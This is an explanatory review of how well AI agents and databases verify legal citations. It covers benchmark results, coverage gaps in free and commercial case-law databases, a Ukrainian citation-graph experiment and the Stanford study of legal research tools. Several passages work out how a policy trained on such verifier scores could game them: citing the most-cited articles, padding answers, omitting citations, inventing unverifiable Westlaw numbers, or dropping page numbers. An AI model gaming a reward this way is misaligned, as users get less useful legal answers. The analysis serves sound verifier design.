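GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms, compared with about one in four for Claude Code. Search raised recall for all five models tested with and without it. It lowered precision for Gemini and the two Qwen models, probably in part because they tended to flag citations missing from CourtListener. Precision would presumably be lower still on ordinary briefs, because the researchers put errors into half of the excerpts.

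Missing documents also use up an agent's limited steps. GPT-5 often repeated failed lookups, and the same citation lookup appeared more than once in 39.7% of its runs. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of runs, sometimes before it had checked every citation.

GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation in the test, but this result probably overstates its ability. *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, a guide by Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, lists separate error codes for two kinds of failed lookup. Code 404 means the citation is valid but not in the database, and 400 means the lookup tool does not recognise the reporter. The benchmark's fakes all used reporters that do not exist, so the error code alone should often separate them from the 132 genuine citations.

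Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* describes a quick review of recent filings with fabricated citations. Most of the filings included at least one fake Westlaw number. These numbers look just like genuine ones, so a reader without a Westlaw subscription cannot tell whether the cited case exists.

Wrong pincites were the hardest errors to find. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong pincites. Checking a pincite requires text that shows where each printed page begins, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

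One brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited them to pages 608–09. GPT-5 found the opinion on CourtListener and confirmed both phrases, but the text had no page markers. At step 28 it found a committee document that placed one phrase on page 608, which was not enough to verify the full page reference. GPT-5 left the page reference pending and did not flag it.

That was the right outcome here, and it followed the researchers' instructions, which told agents not to report a pincite error when an opinion lacked page markers. But the same instruction also lets wrong pincites through. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson based on an earlier version of the experiment, reports that GPT-5's recall on pincites was 18.2% and attributes this to missing page numbers, not the model. The later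 instructions explain how to read page markers where CourtListener has them, which may be why recall rose.

### Why public-domain opinions are hard to obtain

CourtListener added nearly nine million decisions scanned by Harvard's law library, bringing its total to almost ten million (Lissner 2024, *All the Case Law*). It claims to hold more than 99% of US precedential case law, meaning the published decisions that bind later courts, according to *Is CourtListener Reliable?*, a blog post by the company Vaquill AI. This is compatible with the 10% failure rate in the briefs, because lawyers also cite non-precedential decisions and because CourtListener can hold an opinion without its citation.

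The second problem mainly affects recent cases, because Harvard's scans end in 2018. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, explains that about 200 programs collect new decisions from court websites, usually as soon as they appear. The decisions have no volume or page numbers then, because those come from the printed reporter, which is published much later. About 20 states avoid the problem by issuing "neutral" citations that do not depend on a publisher.

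For everything else, Free Law Project has to buy or borrow the books and scan them. Software removes the publisher's editorial additions, which may be copyrighted even though the opinions are not. By April 2026 the project had scanned over 200,000 pages, and nearly two million still lacked good scans and complete data.

Unpublished decisions are a bigger gap. Federal appeals courts designate nearly 90% of their decisions as "unpublished", meaning they do not bind later courts. Lawyers can still cite them as persuasive, and since 2007 a federal rule has stopped appeals courts from forbidding this. Many of these decisions are on Westlaw and Lexis under a proprietary number but do not appear in a printed reporter.

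Some federal appellate decisions are missing even from commercial databases. *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) compared the courts' own statistics with the decisions available in Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. Of roughly 34,000 decisions that resolved federal appeals and similar proceedings on the merits in one year, about 27% were missing from all three. In some years the figure was as high as 40%. The companies seemed unaware of the gap, and representatives of Westlaw and Lexis had told McAlister that their coverage was complete.

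McAlister traces the problem to how courts label their decisions. The commercial databases collect mostly what courts post for free. Decisions labeled "opinions" go on the court's free website, but those labeled "judgments" may be available only through PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. PACER charges 10 cents a page for most documents and has no keyword search, so a reader generally needs the case name or number in advance. The databases do not routinely pay these fees.

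One missing decision is *Jones v. Gelb* (2017), in which a prisoner said an officer had repeatedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat on the ground in full restraints. The appeals court drew on cases from other parts of the country to rule that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously. McAlister says the decision arguably made new law in that court's region, yet none of the three commercial databases has it. A verifier with a Westlaw subscription could wrongly conclude that the case was made up.

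The missing decisions appear to come disproportionately from appeals by prisoners and other criminal defendants, immigrants, and people without lawyers. *Invisible Adjudication* (2018) found that Westlaw lacked many unpublished decisions in immigration appeals, and most of them for some courts. A verifier's error rate could therefore be much higher for questions about deportation than for questions about patents.

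McAlister's percentages are estimates. *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, a response in the same law review, points out that she relied on summary tables and left out the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. Comparing totals also cannot show how many missing decisions contain reasoning worth citing.

CourtListener partly fills the PACER gap with an archive that, according to Free Law Project, holds tens of millions of documents and covers nearly every federal case. This helped GPT-5, because a search sometimes returned a case's docket (the court's log of filings), which showed that the case existed even though the lookup had failed. In August 2026, Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) announced that AI agents on Google's legal platform could search CourtListener directly,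 so the database's remaining gaps now affect more users.

### Canada's single free database

A case's absence from free databases is better evidence that it was invented in Canada than in the US, where no court could reasonably assume that a simple search of one free database would show whether a case exists. CanLII, a non-profit database maintained by Canada's law societies, gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In 2025 an Ontario human rights tribunal remarked that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

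The advantage is smaller for older cases, and people currently benefit from it more than software does. Liu and colleagues note that CanLII does not allow automated agents to use its database. An automated Canadian verifier that follows this rule may have to rely on the open web, while a litigant with no legal training can use CanLII to settle the question in a minute.

### What a failed lookup proves

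How much a failed lookup should count depends on the database's coverage and on how often the author of the text invents cases. Suppose that a share *h* of the citations are invented, that the database finds a share *c* of the genuine ones, and that it never finds an invented one. The lookup then fails for all the invented citations and for a share 1 − *c* of the genuine ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a missing citation is invented is

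*P*(invented | not found) = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*))

A failed lookup multiplies the odds that a citation is invented by 1/(1 − *c*), which is 2 at 50% coverage, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The table applies this formula to the false-citation rates that the Princeton researchers measured for three generations of ChatGPT.

| Coverage of genuine citations | GPT-4o, mid-2024 (*h* = 1.23%) | GPT-5.1 (*h* = 6.57%) | GPT-3.5 (*h* = 25%) |
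|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 7% | 25% |
| 50% | 2% | 12% | 40% |
| 90% | 11% | 41% | 77% |
| 99% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 99% | over 99% |

At 90% coverage, close to CourtListener's rate on the briefs, a GPT-5.1 citation missing from the database is still more likely to be genuine than invented. Coverage would have to exceed 93% for invention to be more likely, and reach about 99.6% for a verifier to be 95% sure that a missing citation was invented. A failed lookup is weaker evidence of invention when the model is more reliable, so a checker that worked well on GPT-3.5 would raise mostly false alarms on the best GPT-4o release.

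These figures are probably too high for CourtListener, because the measured rates include citations that pair one case's name with another's reporter reference. Looking up such a citation returns a real case, and the verifier can catch the error by comparing names. If half of GPT-5.1's false citations were of this kind, the 41% would fall to 26%.

A second failed search is only weak evidence that a citation is invented. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 genuine citations that the lookup had missed, or 30%. If a verifier matches this rate and never confirms an invented case, a second failed search multiplies the odds of invention by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. This raises the probability of invention from 41% to about 50%, so the verifier should still return "uncertain".

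The calculation also assumes the same coverage for every citation, but whether CourtListener can find a citation depends heavily on its format. Coverage of Westlaw numbers is close to zero, so a failed lookup leaves the probability of fabrication almost unchanged, at about 7% for GPT-5.1 (or higher, if models invent Westlaw numbers more often than other citations). For an older case in a major printed reporter, coverage may be near 99%, in which case a failed lookup raises the probability to about 88%. A citation to a reporter volume from after 2018 falls in between. A verifier would make better use of the database if it checked the citation's format and date first.

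A reward that ignores these differences would favour famous cases under the strict default, even when an unpublished decision is closer to the facts. Under the lenient default, it would favour invented Westlaw numbers, because checking a free database will almost never disprove them.

Practice Source notes that federal appeals courts already require lawyers who cite an unpublished decision to supply a copy, and proposes that trial courts do the same. A similar rule could work for automated verification. If a policy had to retrieve an opinion before citing it, the verifier could check the text directly without finding the case in its own database. The policy would then need paid access to the subscription databases or PACER during training.

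## Ukrainian statute citations and the size of the reference database

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) checked the same legal answers from four language models against a smaller and a larger version of a Ukrainian database. The share of citations that looked invented fell from 15–21% with the smaller version to about 1% or less with the larger one.

Failed lookups in US case law concern court opinions, but Ukrainian lawyers mostly cite articles of legal codes, such as Article 42 of the Criminal Procedure Code, which lists a suspect's rights. There are far fewer articles than court opinions, so it should be easier to include them all in a database. The experiment shows how misleading the results can be when the database is incomplete.

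### One set of answers, two databases

The database is a citation graph, a network that links court decisions to the statute articles they cite. Software builds it from Ukraine's national register of court decisions, without human annotators. The citation grounding score is the share of an answer's statute citations that appear anywhere in the graph. If an answer cites five articles and the graph contains four of them, it scores 0.8. This default scoring is strict because an article counts as an error if no collected decision cites it.

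Ovcharov asked the four models 100 questions on seven areas of law. The sparse graph, from May 2026, held about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. Ten weeks later, a new version built from the same register held 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The answers, the software that extracted their citations and the formula stayed the same.

| Model | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
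|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 |

The ranking changed too, with Haiku falling from first to third and Nova Pro rising from third to first. Neither ranking is reliable, because no two models differed significantly on either graph when Ovcharov repeatedly resampled the 100 questions to estimate the uncertainty.

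The sparse graph also suggested weaknesses in particular areas of law. On family law, Nova Pro scored 0.46 with the sparse graph and 1.00 with the dense graph. The sparse graph contained few citations to the Family Code, so it rejected real articles.

A fifth system, LEX Chat, provided the clearest evidence of this. Ovcharov excluded it from the comparison because it retrieves documents from the same register that supplies the graph, which could inflate its score. Asked about liability for customs violations, LEX Chat cited Articles 461–466 of the Customs Code, the whole chapter on the subject. The sparse graph contained none of these articles, so the answer scored 0. In total, the sparse graph flagged 54 of LEX Chat's citations, and a separate registry of legislation showed that all 54 were real.

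An earlier version of the paper treated the sparse scores as hallucination rates and the 54 false alarms as a sign that the metric was cautious. The rates looked plausible partly because a previous study had found false citations in 17–33% of responses from leading legal AI tools. Ovcharov now concludes that the flags gave no information about whether a citation was invented.

### Why a small graph favours common citations

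The dense graph also covers more types of citation than the sparse one, so size might not explain the whole difference. To isolate its effect, Ovcharov simulated smaller graphs by keeping a random share *p* of the dense graph's records. An article with *k* records stays in the graph if at least one of them survives, which has the probability

*P*(article is in the graph) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The sparse graph had roughly 0.15% as many records as the dense one. At that rate, an article with 100 citations has a 14% chance of appearing in the graph, one with 1,000 has a 78% chance, and one with 10,000 is almost certain to appear. The score therefore depends heavily on how often courts cite an article, even when every article is real.

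The simulation predicted the four models' sparse scores with an average error of 0.018, although it used no information about the models beyond which articles they had cited. All four came within 0.05 of their dense-graph scores once the graph had about 9.6 million records, 20 times as many as the sparse graph. That threshold may not hold elsewhere, or even for another Ukrainian graph, because real collection is not random. A program might download records one court or one year at a time and miss whole areas of law.

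Ovcharov describes the result as a dilemma. The models' scores differ when the graph is sparse, but the differences reflect the graph's coverage. A dense graph gives more trustworthy verdicts, but it shrinks the gap between the best and worst model from 0.064 to 0.010, which is too small to separate them with 100 questions.

This dilemma depends partly on the models tested, which rarely invented article numbers. A model that invented one in ten would score about 0.9 on the dense graph and stand out. The lookup could still be useful for catching unusually bad models, but it is little help in deciding which of several good ones to trust.

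### Invented, repealed or missing from the index

The dense graph rejected only four distinct citations to the legal codes, out of 1,108. Ovcharov looked them up in the registry of legislation:

| Rejected citation | What the registry shows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Housing Code, Article 393 | The code ends at Article 193 | Invented |
| Civil Code, Article 1522 | The code ends at Article 1308 | Invented |
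| Labour Code, Article 210 | The article is in force | Real, but no collected decision cites it |
| Labour Code, Article 261 | No text in any edition, though the code runs to Article 265 | Unknown |

Articles 262 and 264 of the Labour Code are also missing from the registry, which suggests that Parliament repealed all three, though the registry may instead have failed to collect the old text. The lookup returns "not found" in all these cases, even though one citation is correct and another may only be out of date. With a complete official text and its history of amendments, a reviewer could distinguish these cases.

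A successful lookup shows only that an article exists, not that it supports the claim or was in force on the relevant date. Ovcharov defines a score for each of these two properties but has not computed either. The extraction software recognises only 16 codes and the Constitution, so a model could invent a named law without losing points.

### What the score would teach a model

Ovcharov did not train a model on the citation grounding score, so the following is an inference from the score's formula and from how GRPO turns scores into advantages.

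Suppose a policy writes three answers to the customs question. The first cites the six relevant articles. The second cites only the Criminal Code's article on theft, which is irrelevant but appears in 3.3 million decisions, according to Ovcharov's *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026). The third cites nothing, and the paper defines the score of such an answer as 1.

| Answer | Sparse score | Sparse advantage | Dense score | Dense advantage |
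|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six relevant articles | 0 | −1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| The theft article | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| No citations | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | 0 |

With the sparse graph, training would make the only useful answer less likely. Over many questions, the policy would learn to cite the articles that courts cite most, or none at all. It could also pad its answers, since adding six common but irrelevant articles to the customs answer would raise its score from 0 to 0.5.

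A small reference database would be most likely to miss new provisions, since courts have had little time to cite them. Court decisions cited Article 12 of Ukraine's Consumer Credit Act 46 times in 2007–2019 and 28,683 times in 2020–2026. A small sample of the earlier decisions would probably have missed it.

The dense graph removes most of this bias, but almost every citation then passes, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The few remaining gaps could still have a large effect. Suppose seven of eight answers score 1 and the eighth scores 0.8 because one of its five citations is to Article 210 of the Labour Code, the real article missing from the graph. The eighth answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the others get +0.38 each. Because GRPO rescales the scores, the penalty would be just as large if the eighth answer had scored 0.99.

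An answer without citations gets full marks with either graph, so leaving them out is always the safest choice. In the experiment, the four models gave no recognisable citation for 6 to 9 questions each, and LEX Chat gave none for 21. The paper excludes these answers from its averages, but a training reward has to give them some score. Requiring a minimum number of citations would not be enough, because the policy could meet it by citing common articles, so the reward would also have to check relevance.

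### The paper's own training experiment

Ovcharov did use the graph for training in a different way, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two texts without computing a reward for each answer. Each pair of texts came from one of 2,244 court decisions from 2024. The preferred text contained the decision's real citations, and the rejected text was identical except for one corrupted citation. After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, preferred the text with the real citations in 99.7% of validation pairs, averaged over three runs.

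Most of these pairs were so easy that high accuracy on them doesn't show the model had learned any law. In about a quarter, the corrupted citation had an article number between 9000 and 9999, which is higher than any in a Ukrainian code. In about half, it named a different code, which often clashed with the surrounding text. Accuracy passed 95% within 30 of the 339 training steps, which also suggests the task was easy.

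For the remaining quarter, Ovcharov replaced the article with a random one from the same code. These pairs look harder, but the model may have had a shortcut here too. Real citations tend to be to common articles and random replacements do not, so preferring familiar article numbers would often give the right answer. Ovcharov didn't test this, or whether the trained model cited the law more accurately in its own answers. A better test would use neighbouring articles as replacements, or provisions no longer in force on the date of the decision.

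### Claims that are true in one place and false in another

Even a complete Ukrainian database would not help check a claim about Polish law, so a verifier has to identify which jurisdiction a claim is about before it can choose a database. Alabama, for example, can deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, but Alaska has no law that allows this, so the claim "the state can recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits" has no correct verdict unless it specifies the state.

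A verifier can easily lose the name when it splits an answer into atomic claims, especially if the answer gives the name only once, at the beginning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating lost context as important if restoring it would change the verdict.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, on matters such as tax and unemployment insurance. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of their replies to English prompts assumed US law, and 53.3% of their replies to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. If a model assumes the wrong country, a verifier built on a similar model might make the same assumption and confirm the error.

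Models also mix up places even when the question names one. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models without search for three income limits in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Of the 153 limits, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure twice in a row for 25, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. For infants in New Mexico, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% of the federal poverty level. A verifier that searched for "infant Medicaid limit 405%" could well find a New York page and mark the claim as supported.

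Incomplete records can also exaggerate this kind of error. If Feng had counted every wrong answer that matched another state's figure, the totals would have been 47 and 37 instead of 25 and 10. For example, Claude's figure of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matched Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's own limit in 2018.

The gap can be much wider between jurisdictions. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three models which articles of two data protection laws covered particular subjects. The models were right 94–100% of the time on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but only 7–40% of the time on the Saudi law, whether the questions were in English or Arabic.

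Some questions had no valid answer under Saudi law. For example, the GDPR gives people a right to move their data to another service, but the Saudi law does not. The models still cited a Saudi article in 48% of such cases. The cited article numbers were generally within the law's real range, and two articles accounted for 22 wrong citations. A lookup like Ovcharov's, which only checks that an article exists, would accept most of these wrong citations.

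### Finding the right state's law

There is less direct evidence on how often verifiers retrieve the wrong jurisdiction's law. The closest comes from Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), whose *Benchmarking Legal RAG* tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in US states. Their own tool, STARA, gave 181 "yes" answers that the official survey contradicted, and in two of these it cited another state's law.

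That rate is low, but STARA searches only one state's statutes at a time. A verifier that searches the open web may make this mistake more often because it isn't limited to one state. Laws on the same subject often use similar wording, and *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) found that this similarity leads search systems to return passages from the wrong legal document.

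Most of STARA's apparent errors came from gaps in the reference data. Government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling the survey, but Afane and colleagues found that 135 of the 181 disputed answers were correct and were based on provisions the survey had missed. For instance, West Virginia has a law like Alabama's on overpaid food stamps, but the survey did not list it. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

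STARA also had gaps because it searched only statutes. It could not find the rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that accept a search for part-time work, because those rules are in regulations or official policy. Other rules may not be online at all. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests models on food stamp questions, reports that models struggle when the answer depends on local office procedures that state websites do not publish. Web search alone raised the average score by about 4.5 percentage points, while letting models ask follow-up questions raised it by 24.5. A verifier usually cannot ask such questions, so it should return "uncertain" if the claim does not identify the place.

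When the context does identify the law, software can recover it. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) describes a system that processed 67,868 citations in legal answers, of which 48,649 did not name the law. The system infers the law from the surrounding text or the question, works out which version and provision the citation refers to, and checks whether the answer uses the provision's wording. In one answer from March 2024, a citation gave only an article and clause, but the Labour Code was named 145 characters earlier. The system chose the 2019 code, which was in force on that date, over the 2012 one, and found that the answer quoted the clause in full.

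## Licensed legal and medical databases and the errors that remain

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main subscription databases of US law, contain many decisions that free databases lack. A verifier with access to them would leave fewer claims uncertain, but would still make mistakes about the documents it finds. In 2024 a team led by Stanford researchers tested AI research tools that the two publishers had built on their own collections. Depending on the product, about 17% to 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

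These tools answer questions instead of checking claims, but like a search-augmented verifier, they retrieve documents and have a language model read them. An error in either step could also make a verifier's verdict wrong.

### The Stanford test

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three commercial products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, which, like Westlaw, belongs to Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching any documents.

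Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exams. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, who had not seen their grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

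The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains false information, or if it is correct but cites a source that does not support it. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "yes" is accurate with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* but a hallucination with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A "yes" without a citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.

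| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Magesh, Surani and colleagues' journal version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) gives the same range of 17% to 33%.

These rates are per answer, whereas most verifiers score individual claims. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one error. Length may also explain part of the difference between Westlaw, whose answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis, whose answers averaged 219. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's length.

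Ask Practical Law AI failed to fully answer most questions because its collection is so small. A licensed source can therefore have evidence gaps too.

### The publishers' objections and newer tests

The first version of the Stanford study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not the company's Westlaw product, AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not designed for researching cases and statutes, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The Stanford team replied that the company had refused several requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also criticised the researchers for quoting a Westlaw executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he meant the product they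 had not tested. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

In response to the updated results, Thomson Reuters said that its own tests on real customer questions showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims that they had eliminated hallucinations. They do not claim to measure the error rate on typical questions, which only the companies could know. Both sides could be right, since they used different kinds of questions. The 90% is also not directly comparable with the 42% accuracy the study found for Westlaw, because the researchers counted incomplete answers separately and 67% of Westlaw's answers contained no hallucination.

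LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate and that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues agree that the links lead to real documents but consider this standard too narrow, because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet it. LexisNexis also said it released an improved version in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing the old one.

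The Stanford figures describe products from early 2024, so they are weak evidence of current error rates. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four products scored within four points of one another and at least matched the lawyers on accuracy. The close scores suggest that the specialist products offered little advantage over ChatGPT on these questions.

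The Vals results do not show whether the Westlaw and Lexis tools have improved, because neither was included. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published.

### What goes wrong when the documents are available

Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and assigned each answer one or more likely causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

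| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, or a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread the source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Search can fail because legal terms with similar wording have different meanings. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Search can also fail when the question doesn't contain the words needed to find the relevant law. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

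Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents and then misread them. It cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the lost property, but the Supreme Court had decided the opposite. It also attributed a position on players' intellectual property to the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, when only the defendant had announced that position.

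Court opinions are easy to misread because they describe arguments that the court goes on to reject. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that struck the law down. A verifier that retrieved only the court's description of the law would probably mark a false claim as supported.

### Overruled cases and citators

Lawyers use a citator to find out whether a case is still good law. The citator lists the later decisions that cite the case and shows how they treated it, for example by following, criticising or overruling it. Westlaw's citator is KeyCite, and Lexis's is Shepard's. A red KeyCite flag means a case is no longer good law on at least one point.

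Software can easily list the later decisions that cite a case, as CourtListener does. It is harder to determine whether a later court rejected the case or merely mentioned it, and the publishers pay legal editors to make that judgment. A verifier that relies on a free database may therefore find a genuine opinion that states the claim but miss that a higher court has since overruled it.

A tool with a citator can still rely on overruled law. Asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had a positive Shepard's symbol because no court had overturned it. The symbol applied only to *Reynolds*, not to the older decision that *Reynolds* described.

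Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software generated the answer first and then removed citations that carried Westlaw's red-flag warning. This makes the error harder to find, because readers see the claim without the warning about its source.

A red flag on a case does not refute every claim that relies on it, since the case may still be good law on other points. It would be safer for a verifier to escalate the flagged claim and read the later decision.

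The correct verdict can also change soon after a test. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The article it cited contradicted this, because the region's appeals court had struck down the federal ban on possession in *United States v. Rahimi*. The researchers correctly counted the answer as a hallucination. On 21 June 2024, less than three weeks after the date of their updated manuscript, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and upheld the ban.

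### The right case but the wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested how well models check a citation when given the cited text, so a failed search cannot explain the errors. Each model received a paragraph from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief, with one citation marked. If the citation gave a page number or range, the model received only those pages of the cited case. Otherwise it received the whole opinion. It then had to say whether the citation supported the point, with no option to answer "uncertain".

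Verma took genuine citations and corrupted some of them in three ways. The table shows the share of these errors that the 14 tested model configurations caught.

| Change to the citation | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited earlier in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| A different page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

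In one example, a paragraph quotes the phrase "statements must be analyzed in context" from a court opinion about Donald Trump's casino business. Verma changed the cited page number from 364 to 371, where the opinion discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation, giving the incorrect explanation that the text "explicitly says" something similar.

About two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with an invented claim of this kind. In 92% of the missed cases where the paragraph contained a direct quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the supplied page. Ordinary text-matching software could catch most of these, but it would need to allow for the brackets and omissions that lawyers use in quotations.

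GPT-5 caught 52.8% of wrong page references in the Princeton benchmark, where missing page markers limited its performance. In Verma's study, GPT-5 had the text of the cited page but still caught only 55.5% in court opinions, though it caught 77% in briefs. The two studies use different citations, but the comparison suggests that complete page numbers would solve only part of the problem.

Verma then told the models to check quotations word for word and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. This caught more errors but also caused more false alarms. These are the results for four of the models on court opinions:

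| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Suppose a model's answers contain 100 page citations, of which 10 are wrong. At the rates for the original prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch 6 of the errors and flag 12 valid citations, so two-thirds of its flags would be false. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 would catch about one more error and flag about 6 more valid citations. Claude would catch about 4 errors and flag about 4 valid citations.

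The labels are imperfect. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with the labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the changed pages may support the point by chance, in which case a model that accepted them was right.

Used as a reward, this check would still favour correct page numbers, because GPT-5.4 would accept a correct citation about 87% of the time and one to the wrong page about 40% of the time. But a policy might score higher by leaving out page numbers, because the verifier would then receive the whole opinion, which usually contains the supporting passage. A lawyer would have to search the opinion to find that passage.

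Verma also ran a test that bears on whether models could replace a citator. He replaced a correct citation with a case that the correct one criticises or distinguishes (explains why it does not apply). With the original prompt, models caught 68–100% of these replacements. They caught more of these than of wrong page numbers, although Verma suggests that the replacements may be harder to detect. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the valid citations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged none. Each set had fewer than 40 examples, and no example required a model to find the later decision that overruled a case.

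### Licensed medical sources

Doctors can use similar products. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, has agreements with publishers, including the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. UpToDate, a subscription reference used in many hospitals, has an AI tool that answers from its own expert-written articles. Licences like OpenEvidence's could give a verifier the results and limitations that abstracts leave out, but only for the publishers they cover. A model may still misread the full paper, as all 24 models did with the MedEvidence question about Covid testing in schools.

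UpToDate's articles summarise research, much as Practical Law's guides summarise the law. A verifier with access only to UpToDate could probably confirm the usual treatment for a common disease, but it might find nothing about how often a side effect occurred among patients over 75 in one trial. The high share of incomplete answers from Ask Practical Law AI shows how much a collection of summaries can leave out.

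PubMed marks papers that journals have retracted, which gives medicine a free equivalent of one function of a legal citator. But most outdated findings are never retracted. A larger trial or a new guideline replaces them, and the older paper stays in the index without a warning. A verifier therefore has to search for newer evidence even when it already has a paper that supports the claim.

### What the publishers allow

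Even a paying subscriber may not be allowed to connect a verifier to the database. Magesh and colleagues note that LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited queries sent by software, which was one reason their test had only 202 questions. A developer would need a separate agreement that permits them.

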